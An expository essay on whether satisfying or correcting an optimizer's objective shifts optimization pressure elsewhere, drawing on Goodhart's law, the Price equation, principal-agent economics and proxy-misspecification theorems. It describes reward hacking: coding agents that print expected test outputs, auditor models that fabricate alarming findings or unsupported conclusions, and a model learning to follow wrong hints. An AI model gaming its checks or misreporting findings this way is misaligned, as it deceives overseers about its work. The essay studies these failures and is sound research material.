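# Does satisfying an optimizer's current objective just move its pressure elsewhere?

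## What counts as a satisfied objective and as pressure that moves

Optimization is the repeated adjustment of a system so that a score goes up. Engineers train neural networks this way, breeders improve crops and animals this way, and natural selection does something close to it without anyone directing it. The score usually stands in for something harder to measure, so people who run these processes often find it rising for the wrong reasons, correct the problem, and continue. It is an empirical question whether the push toward a higher score persists after the correction and takes another route. A common view is that it always does, which is plausible and sometimes right, but testing that claim requires some care over what "satisfied" and "pressure" mean.

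### Optimizers, objectives and proxies

An optimizer is any process that repeatedly changes a system to raise a score, called its objective. For example, a teacher might set a quiz every Friday and keep whichever changes to the lessons raised the average mark. The teacher's routine is the optimizer and the average mark is the objective. The school wants pupils to understand the subject, so the mark is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. Optimization pressure is the direction and strength with which the optimizer changes a given feature of the system. In this example, there is pressure toward clear explanation because it raises marks. If the quiz reuses last year's questions, there is also pressure toward drilling last year's answers.

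*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, has a machine-learning case that works the same way. A coding agent, an AI system that writes software, is rewarded for the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a reward model, which developers train on human or AI preferences to grade another model's answers. That sum is the objective, but what the developers want is working software. Correct code raises the sum, but code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected outputs might raise it too. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the order that the true objective would.

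Three optimizers come up repeatedly. One is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which an agent acts, its environment changes, and it receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, now usually a neural network. Training aims to maximize the return, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) defines as the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted. An action that brings an immediate reward can therefore be a poor choice.

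Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers inside it. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, a measure of error, then changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. (The score that rises is the loss with its sign flipped.) Most reinforcement learning of neural networks also uses gradient steps, so the two methods overlap.

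Natural selection needs heritable differences that affect reproduction. It has no written objective, but fitness, roughly the expected number of surviving offspring, serves as one. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) groups gradient descent and selective breeding as processes that accumulate many small selected changes, though it notes that gradient descent does not rely on purely random variation.

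### Pressure as a quantity

From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness and nothing else. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the foxes to illustrate a formula that applies to language models as well. For a feature that anyone can read off an answer, such as its length, the change in the average level over one training step is

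ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how much of the feature an answer has, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The feature becomes more common when training tends to make answers with more of it more likely. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. For features inside the network, a further term covers changes in how the network represents them.

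Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method for language models, has the model answer each question several times. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose there are four answers, two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the right answers happen to be the long ones, the training step makes long answers more likely, even though the reward doesn't depend on length. If all four answers are right, every score is zero, and this question exerts no pressure on length or anything else. Other questions in the batch may still exert some, because they train the same network.

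Soubki and colleagues also observed this in a small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic with another person's suggested answer in the prompt, and they rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, a wrong suggestion had almost no effect. A likely reason is that a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a model that cannot do the arithmetic does better by following a hint that is right half the time.

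Nobody had satisfied or corrected an objective in these runs. Pressure on an untargeted feature can exist from the first step, so finding it after a correction does not show that the correction caused it. The formula also doesn't require the covariances for different features to add up to a fixed total, so the idea that pressure must come out somewhere is an extra assumption. Researchers are starting to settle such questions quantitatively. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

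### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Goodhart's law is the best-known statement about proxies under pressure. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

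*Embedded Agency* (2019) passes on a list of four mechanisms from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so a basketball team that picks players on height alone gets tall players and misses some good ones.
- Extremal: optimization pushes the system out of the range in which proxy and goal went together.
- Causal: proxy and goal share a cause, and pushing on the proxy leaves the goal where it was. In the example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, a reward model picks up on length, and selection then yields longer answers that are no better.
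- Adversarial: the system under training actively manipulates the proxy.

Goodhart's law does not always hold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that it depends on how the gap between the goal and the proxy is distributed, particularly on how often very large gaps occur. They distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Both forms concern a fixed proxy under growing pressure, so they don't cover what happens when the proxy can't be pushed any higher or when somebody repairs it.

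Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its designers intended. Rosu and Wang (2026) encountered it in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained language models to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Their first two rewards were a score for how concerning the findings looked and a yes-or-no reward on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions they had not established. The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, which proved harder to game, and added harmless targets to reduce false alarms.

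### Three ways to satisfy an objective

People call an objective satisfied in at least three situations, and each calls for a different kind of answer.

The score may be saturated, meaning that no higher score is available and it no longer distinguishes better from worse, as when every pupil gets twenty out of twenty. The pressure from that score is then zero, as in the GRPO calculation. The remaining question is whether the system still changes and, if so, what is changing it, perhaps another term in the objective or random variation. Saturation is easy to misjudge because it may affect only part of the objective. When the coding agent passes every test, the visible half of its objective is saturated, but its reward-model score may still have room to rise. A full score also need not mean that the designers have what they want. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed grader can give a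 valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark, and if that mark is the highest available, nothing in the score favours the valid proof.

The score may also have reached a threshold that people chose, such as an average of fifteen. The threshold affects the optimizer only if somebody writes it into the procedure. If the head teacher ends the exercise at fifteen, the pressure ends too. If marks above fifteen earn nothing extra, the objective saturates there. If the teacher continues as before, reaching fifteen changes only how the staff see the result. To distinguish these cases, one has to check whether the procedure changed at the threshold and what the process did beyond it.

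The last situation is a correction, in which designers remove a known error from the score while training continues, as when the school writes fresh questions every week. In an image classifier, the error is often a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general, such as the grass behind most photographed cows. The optimizer can normally still raise its score after a correction, so some pressure remains. The open questions are where that pressure now lies and whether features outside the correction get more of it than they would have without it. The idea that pressure "moves" is clearest in this case.

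### Four outcomes

Suppose the school has brought in its fresh questions. Drilling old answers no longer raises marks, so the teacher stops, and no other bad habit replaces it. The pressure on that feature has ended. This can also happen to a single feature well before the objective is satisfied. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a language model during 20 steps of training on arithmetic word problems. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally rose, and those that correlated negatively generally fell. Both groups levelled off after about three to five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

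Relocation is a rise in pressure on one feature caused by satisfying or correcting another. For example, a teacher whose quiz has been changed starts coaching pupils to guess answers from the wording of the questions, and does so more than a colleague whose class kept the old quiz.

Exposure looks similar from outside, but it makes an old weakness visible without any rise in the pressure on it. For example, marks drop, and the pupils turn out to be unable to do fractions. They couldn't before either, but the memorized answers hid it.

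Pressure on other features may also decrease. With memorization useless, the teacher spends the time on explanation, and coaching in quiz tricks declines along with the drilling. Something similar may have happened to Rosu and Wang's auditors. The realism of their investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0 during training with the new reward, although the researchers had not optimized for realism separately. But those figures compare the start of training with the end, so they don't show whether realism would also have risen under the old rewards.

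Several of these outcomes can occur together, each on a different feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) sort corrections to reward models in a related way, by whether true quality rose and whether any other spurious feature changed. If no other feature changed, the correction is a success when quality rose, an overcorrection when it fell, and a silent non-event when it stayed the same. If another feature did change, the correction is a contaminated success when quality rose and bias substitution when it did not. A change in either direction counts, so a fix for length that also reduced flattery would get the same label as one that increased it. The direction matters a good deal when asking whether pressure has moved elsewhere.

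### What a test needs

To tell these outcomes apart, an experimenter needs a second run that is identical except for the change. Lamparth and colleagues found that a penalty on long answers made a language model terser but also overconfident. For comparison, they repeated the training four times with the penalty set to zero, using a different random seed each time. Without such runs, an experimenter could mistake the effects of training itself for effects of the correction. The comparison also separates exposure from relocation. If the class with the old quiz does just as badly when tested directly on fractions, the new questions revealed the weakness rather than causing it.

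The experimenter must also measure off-target features, those the change was not aimed at but may affect, in both runs. No list of these is complete, so even if none of the listed features change, pressure may have moved to something nobody thought to measure.

Evaluators also have to take the measurements after optimization, because Lamparth and colleagues proved that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers cannot, in general, show how training will turn out. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, correction and collection of answers, but a different starting model for training in each. Every possible benchmark on the fixed answers gives identical results in all four cases, even one that uses the true quality of each answer. Yet training leads to a success in one case, a contaminated success in another, and substitution and overcorrection in the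 remaining two. A companion theorem shows that evaluators can tell the four apart if they also measure true quality and the other spurious features in the outputs of the models trained with and without the correction.

Few kinds of evidence meet all of these needs. Evolving populations add further complications. They can reach a fitness plateau, where the best fitness stops rising. In artificial life, where the organisms are computer programs, other features may keep changing during a plateau. Populations with rivals can also enter Red Queen dynamics, in which they must keep adapting because their competitors are adapting too, so the objective itself changes. The table shows what each kind of evidence can supply.

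| Kind of evidence | Equal run without the change | Off-target features in both runs | Behaviour after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | Yes, by calculation | Only those in the model | By derivation only |
| Training continued past the target | Possible, but one run before and after is the easier comparison | Yes, if researchers record them | Yes |
| Removing one cue from an image classifier | Yes | Yes, for known cues | Yes, after retraining |
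| Correcting one bias in a reward model | Yes | Yes, for a chosen list | Only if someone optimizes against the corrected model |
| Blocking one exploit in a coding agent | Yes, at the cost of a second training run | Partly, since new exploits are hard to list in advance | Yes |
| Artificial life | Yes, by replaying a saved population | Yes | Yes |
| Competing agents | Partly, by freezing the opponent | Yes | Yes, against a changing target |
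| Case collections and developers' reports | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, but without a plan made beforehand |

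## What mathematical models predict

Mathematical models can show which assumptions imply that pressure always moves. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, an article on proxies in government, evolution and AI, argues informally that when a complex system pursues a goal by optimizing an imperfect proxy, a pressure emerges that pushes the proxy away from the goal. Several researchers have proved similar theorems. Most of these concern a proxy that can always go higher, so applying them to an objective that is already satisfied takes some care.

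### Attributes that share resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a robot. A state of the world is a list of numbers called attributes, and the person is better off whenever any of them rises. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so raising any attribute adds to a cost that can't exceed a fixed budget. Nobody can write down everything they care about, so the robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes.

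One example is a service that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being. The true value is 16. As the robot raises the proxy, it shifts resources toward revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, the true value is at its maximum of 20. The proxy is then 10 and can still rise, so the robot keeps shifting resources. It ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a true value of 14.1, lower than at the start.

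Theorem 1 describes this end state for any proxy that omits at least one attribute and is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute it includes. If the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there.

The proof shows by contradiction that well-being, which the proxy leaves out, must end at its floor. Suppose it were above its floor in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could then use those resources to increase revenue a little, which would raise the proxy. So the supposed final state would not have the highest possible proxy score, which contradicts the model's assumption that optimization eventually reaches that score.

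The proof depends on all of its assumptions. If diversity used none of the resources that revenue needs, cutting it would free nothing for revenue. If the optimization ended early, the service might stay near its best value of 20. And if the objective were saturated, so that revenue stopped counting above some level, there might be nothing to gain by spending the freed resources. Theorem 1 does not cover saturated objectives.

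Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that having the unnamed attributes at their floors may not be bad, but their second theorem gives conditions under which it is. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unnamed attribute must have a low enough floor. Under these conditions, optimizing the proxy eventually takes the true value below any given level.

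In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that this condition has two problems. It excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. It also doesn't guarantee a loss when the floors are high. In his example, happiness x and beauty y can't be negative and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Optimization ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0, which is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3) but a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2). Neth proposes a condition that depends on the starting point. Optimization ends in a loss if some feature that the proxy omits starts above its floor and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the start.

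The content service example also shows how corrections work in this model. If the proxy includes only revenue, the robot ends with 10 units of revenue and nothing else, for a true value of 10. Adding engagement to the proxy raises the true value to 14.1, adding diversity raises it to 17.3, and adding well-being raises it to 20. Well-being stays at zero until the designers include it. Optimizing the first proxy had already reduced it to zero, before any corrections were made, so the decline of the omitted attributes was not caused by corrections moving pressure onto them.

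Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy also weights the included attributes as the person does, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. The second is to keep changing the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra true value from raising it slightly, divided by the extra resources used. If the proxy always includes the most sensitive attributes and the robot moves slowly and without waste, true value keeps rising until the most sensitive omitted attribute is as sensitive as those in the proxy. The designers can reach the best possible state by combining the two remedies and always trading the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive.

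Neth objects that these remedies require designers to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and that designers who could do so would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest routine in which people stop optimizing when they notice things getting worse, look for a better proxy and start again. This only requires them to know whether true value is going up or down, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement on the starting point.

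### The same problem in economics

Economists had studied a similar problem thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance, and the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. In most of their analysis, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so work on one task makes work on every other task more burdensome. A larger bonus for one task therefore draws effort away from the rest.

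They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills in the tests. In a version of the model with one tested and one untested skill, the best bonus rate for the tested skill is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

divided by a positive term that grows with the noise in the test and the teacher's dislike of risk. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the tested and the untested skill. C₁₂ is how much effort on one skill raises the burden of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the burden of teaching the untested skill grows with effort on that skill.

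If the skills compete for the teacher's effort, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should offer a smaller bonus than the tested skill alone would justify. The best bonus can even be negative. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, C₁₂ is negative, and the bonus should be larger, because paying for the tested skill also increases effort on the untested one. So even in this theory, pressure on a proxy does not have to reduce effort on other tasks.

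Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people like to work up to a point even without a bonus, which matters when an objective is already satisfied. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. Without some attention to detail, the job is worthless. A bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. With a fixed wage, the builder still works as much as feels comfortable and doesn't mind how that effort is divided, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. The fixed wage is therefore the best contract of the kind they consider, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

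### Ten units of effort

A small example can test the step from these models to the claim that pressure always moves. An optimizer has ten units of effort to divide among three activities. Activity x is useful and the designers measure it, y is useful but they can't measure it, and z is an empty signal, such as a confident tone, that the score happens to reward slightly. The designers need only six units of x, so they cap its contribution:

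score = min(x, 6) + 0.1z

Each unit of x adds 1 to the score until x reaches 6, after which more x adds nothing. Only z can then raise the score, so the other four units go to z and bring the score to 6.4. Without the cap, all ten units would have gone to x and z would have stayed at zero. The cap therefore caused the rise in z, which makes this relocation in the strict sense.

If the designers remove the z term and keep the cap, the score is 6 once x reaches 6, whether the four remaining units go to x, y or z or stay idle. An optimizer that follows the slope of the score then stops changing the allocation, because the slope is zero. A process with random variation may keep moving among the tied allocations, but it has no tendency toward any of them. If each unit used also subtracts a small amount from the score, the tie disappears and the optimizer stops at six units.

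| Score | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.1z | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| min(x, 6) + 0.1z | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| min(x, 6) | 6 or more | any of the rest | any of the rest |
| min(x, 6) − 0.01 per unit of effort | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| min(x, 6) + 0.1z − 0.2 per unit of effort | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, z still earns a reward, but too little to justify the effort of producing it, so the optimizer puts no effort into z. Pressure moves elsewhere only if an incentive remains after the objective is satisfied and is large enough to justify the effort of acting on it. Spare capacity alone is not enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who has spare hours but no reason to prefer one use of them to another, is a human example of the third row.

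In this example, the exchange proof fails when the cap applies and there is no z term. Once x is at 6, moving a unit from y to x gains nothing, so y can stay above its floor. With the z term, y drops to zero again because moving a unit from y to z gains 0.1.

A remaining incentive can be very small and still determine where all the spare effort goes, because nothing larger competes with it. A small reward can also outweigh a larger one if the agent can collect it more often. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent receives a large reward M for reaching its final goal, but then has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. The proxy mistakenly adds a reward of M/20 for every step the agent spends at a useful stopping point along the way. If M is large and the wait is long enough, the policy with the highest average proxy reward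 stays at the stopping point and never goes on to the goal. Designers therefore can't dismiss an error in a score just because its coefficient is small.

### The price of a constraint

Lagrange multipliers measure the remaining incentive. The multiplier on a limit, usually written λ, is the rate at which the best possible score would rise if the limit were loosened slightly. In the example, the limit is x + y + z ≤ 10, so λ is roughly how much an eleventh unit of effort would add to that score.

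With no cap on x, an eleventh unit of effort would go to x and add 1, so λ, the value of one more unit of effort, is 1. Activity z returns only 0.1 per unit, so it gets no effort. With the cap, the eleventh unit could only go to z, so λ falls to 0.1. Activity z now receives effort because its return equals λ. The cap makes z worth the effort by lowering λ, without changing the reward for z.

If the designers also remove the z term, an eleventh unit adds nothing to the objective, so λ is zero. λ is also zero when effort carries a small penalty and the optimizer stops at six units, leaving four unused. Under a general rule called complementary slackness, the multiplier on a limit (here λ) times the unused amount is zero at the optimum. A constraint with some of its limit unused therefore has a multiplier of zero, and loosening it slightly would change nothing.

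The rule also applies to a target. Suppose the designers tell the optimizer to maximize 0.1z while keeping x at 6 or more. It puts six of its ten units into x and four into z. Raising the requirement to seven would take one unit from z and lower the objective by 0.1. If they instead tell it to maximize x with the same requirement, it puts all ten units into x, four more than required, and raising the requirement to seven would change nothing. So a requirement affects the result only when another part of the objective conflicts with it.

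The shadow price shows whether spare effort still has a use, but not whether that use is good. If the designers could find even a weak measure of y and rewarded that instead of z, the optimizer would put the four units into something they want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of changing the proxy relies on this. Their sensitivities measure how much the person's true utility would rise per extra unit of budget spent on each attribute. When all the sensitivities are equal and the budget is fully spent, no reallocation can help.

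### Capped goals and agents that are never certain

In the ten-unit example, the optimizer knows exactly how much x it has. People have long disputed whether a cap would still end the pressure if the optimizer did not know this, and the answer depends on how it makes decisions.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing in the 1950s for a way of choosing that he thought described people better than maximization. He assumed that people have limited information and limited ability to calculate, and that they come across options one at a time. They set an aspiration level and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, may accept the first offer above a certain price. Once people find an option that is good enough, they stop searching, and the pressure ends. But Simon added that if good options turn out to be easy to find, people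 raise their aspiration level and resume the search.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a finite goal would not make a powerful AI system stop. Suppose a system assigns a value of 1 to making a million paperclips and 0 to failing, and it maximizes expected utility, the average of these values weighted by their probabilities. Its expected utility is then its probability of success. Bostrom also assumes that the system is never completely certain it has succeeded, since it might have miscounted, and that it can always do more to reduce the doubt, such as counting again or building better sensors. If nothing else in its goal counts against doing so, the system has a reason to go on using resources indefinitely to make success slightly more probable.

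The conclusion follows from the premises. It is a case of a remaining incentive, because once the paperclips are finished, the pressure shifts to becoming more certain that they are. The easiest premise to change concerns the utility lost by recounting. Suppose the system starts with a 1% doubt and each recount halves it. The first recount adds 0.005 to expected utility, and the second adds 0.0025. If each recount also subtracts 0.001, the system stops after three. If it subtracts a hundredth of that, the system stops after nine. A fixed loss per recount therefore ends the process, but the stopping point depends on how much utility the system loses by using resources. The designers also have to include losses to other people, which they might also leave out of a proxy.

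Another reply is to build a satisficer that accepts any plan with, for instance, at least a 95% chance of success. Bostrom answered that such a rule permits modest plans but does not require them. A plan to turn a continent into paperclip factories also has more than a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips, so the system will choose it if it considers it first. As with the tie in the ten-unit example, the objective does not rank the acceptable options, so the choice depends on the order of the search.

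Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, proposed in 2016, fill that gap by specifying how the system searches. The designers choose a base distribution of actions that they consider reasonably safe, such as the actions people would take in the same situation. The system ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the best tenth if q = 0.1. Each action is then at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If people would take some disastrous action once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most once in a hundred thousand. A maximizer would take it every time if it had the highest score.

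In the Price equation, ω is the factor by which an action's probability changes. A quantilizer caps ω at 1/q, which limits how far the pressure on bad features can move them but does not remove that pressure.

Taylor's guarantee requires a base distribution that is safe enough. If one action in ten is disastrous and these actions score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks one of them. The limit also applies only to a single choice. If the quantilizer makes three choices in a row, some sequences can become a thousand times as likely as under the base distribution. A quantilizer gives up some performance too, because it rarely picks an excellent action that people would almost never take.

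### How rarely a proxy is safe

Because remaining incentives move the pressure, designers might look for a proxy whose remaining incentives are all harmless. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied how often this is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, the first scores strictly higher on the proxy and the second scores strictly higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can't lower the true reward.

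In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it sometimes gives no credit for an improvement but never scores a worse result higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

The proxy in the safe case becomes hackable if the robot can act at random instead of only making definite choices. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, then earns 0.5 from the proxy and has a true value of 0.5, whereas cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy but has a true value of 1.

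Skalse and colleagues proved that proxy rewards are hackable in general. Among all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has a fixed direction of increase in the space of these frequencies. If the two directions differ, some change in policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Considering only policies that come close to the highest proxy score does not help, because such changes are still possible among them. If the designers allow only a finite list of policies, though, useful unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward always exist.

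A completely saturated objective gives every policy the same reward, so it exerts no pressure and is unhackable. A cap that applies to only part of the range does not give this protection. Skalse and colleagues compare a smooth, bell-shaped true reward with a proxy that is high in one region and low outside it. They find a gamble between two places that has a higher expected true reward than staying put, but a lower expected proxy reward.

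The theorem suggests that a proxy will need correcting until it ranks every policy correctly, because before then some change in policy can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward. But it does not show that an optimizer will find that change. The definition of hackability also counts harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would score badly on its proxy and very well on the true reward. This makes the pair hackable, but nobody has to worry that training will produce such a robot. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

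### Two results from 2026

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information a proxy must contain to be safe. Their agent understands its environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, which depends only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. They compare it with two baselines. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to suit it, which is probably disastrous. They call a result catastrophic if its true value is below a threshold somewhere between these two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy needs at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

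(1 / a) × D(V, v)

Here V is the threshold, and v is the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are, and it grows as v approaches zero. Each specific outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The highest of these averages is a, the measure of attainability. If specific outcomes are rarely attainable, the proxy has to be right about many alternatives.

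The theorem holds only under strong conditions. The agent has to maximize fully. The true rewards of different outcomes have to be independent draws from the same distribution, so that learning one outcome's reward reveals nothing about another's. The set of outcomes the agent can reach must not depend on how good they are. A second theorem relaxes the independence condition by letting groups of outcomes share a reward, and a similar formula holds for the groups.

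Whether the bound is alarming depends on the values used. With a threshold of 0.5, v at 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million, it comes to about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The claim that no practical proxy is safe depends on these rough estimates.

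Marklund and colleagues observe that designers can usually patch a reward to exclude any particular failure they know of, but there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. In their model, if the designers rule out the agent's favourite outcome, the agent moves to the attainable outcome with the next-highest proxy reward, which may be just as bad. But the model assumes that an incentive remains after the patch, because the agent always maximizes whatever ranking is left.

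They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. No matter how little information the designers can supply, some proxy containing only that much information does better than the harmless baseline if the agent optimizes it weakly enough. The result requires only that some of the equally promising uninformed policies turn out better than others. It fits the pattern in the content service, where the true value rose before it fell.

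*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a test before deployment could screen out catastrophic proxies. The paper defines a proxy as catastrophic if optimizing it hard enough, by any method and from any starting point, drives human value to its lowest possible level.

The simplest model has a finite number of states, and the test limits the share of states on which the proxy and human values may disagree. If people regard no state as perfect, a single disagreement is enough to make the proxy catastrophic. For example, a railway agent might value three of the four settings of two switches exactly as people do but give the top score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of them and at least one other state, provided that people assign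 at least three different values. The more states people regard as perfect, the more errors this requires. With 100 states, 20 of them perfect, it takes at least 21 errors.

When the states form a continuum, no such test is strict enough, because a catastrophic proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still have a very narrow spike in value at the worst state. The proof shows only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues call this example unnatural and do not estimate how likely training is to produce a similar one.

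In Cross and colleagues' last model, the proxy includes every attribute that people care about, unlike the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but it may weigh the attributes differently than people do. If the possible states are bounded, optimizing some proxy of this kind lowers human value to that of the worst state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For example, a restaurant agent whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In the content service example, if the proxy includes all four attributes but counts revenue ten times as heavily as the others, the robot ends at a true value of about 12.8, lower than the 14.1 it reached when the proxy left two attributes out.

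## Training that continues after the target is met

The most direct test is to let an optimizer reach its objective, keep it running and record what changes. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with neural networks that fit their training data perfectly. A large network has far more weights than it needs to fit the data, so its perfect solutions form connected curves and surfaces. Training can move the weights along these without introducing any errors.

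### Drift at zero loss

The smallest example has two weights, u and v. The network outputs their product and the correct output is 1, so the loss is

L = (uv − 1)² / 2

Every point on the curve uv = 1 meets the target exactly, including (4, 0.25), (2, 0.5) and (1, 1). If gradient descent starts at (4, 0.25), it stays there, because the slope of the loss is zero at that point.

Now suppose the trainer adds label noise. Before each step, a coin toss changes the correct answer from 1 to either 1.5 or 0.5. If r is the network's error against that noisy answer and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, then one step changes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru. The noise averages out to zero, so one might expect the weights to jitter around (4, 0.25) or wander off at random. But squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

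new (u² − v²) = old (u² − v²) × (1 − η²r²)

The terms that depend on the sign of r cancel, so an error in either direction brings u² and v² slightly closer together, while the ordinary gradient keeps pulling uv back to 1. Together, these move the weights along the curve to (1, 1), the point on the curve where u² + v² is smallest. That sum is about 16.1 at (4, 0.25), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1).

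The drift is slow. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights return to the curve within a few dozen steps of being moved off it, but the gap between u² and v² takes roughly 26,000 steps to halve, and the weights need about 200,000 steps to get close to (1.03, 0.98).

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this for networks of any shape with a squared loss in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. The relevant quantity is the sum of the squared slopes of the network's output with respect to each weight, averaged over the training examples. Under label noise, a perfect solution attracts the weights only if this quantity is at a local minimum among the perfect solutions. In the two-weight network, the slopes are v and u, so the quantity is u² + v².

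In one experiment, a small network learned to draw a curve through a set of points. Without label noise, training stopped at the first perfect fit, with a curve about 5.2 units long. With label noise, the network fitted the points about as well, then straightened its curve over a much longer period, shortening it to about 4.3 units. In another experiment, networks had to recover a 100-by-100 matrix from 2,500 measurements. Training error soon reached zero with and without label noise, but the error on new measurements fell to zero only with the noise.

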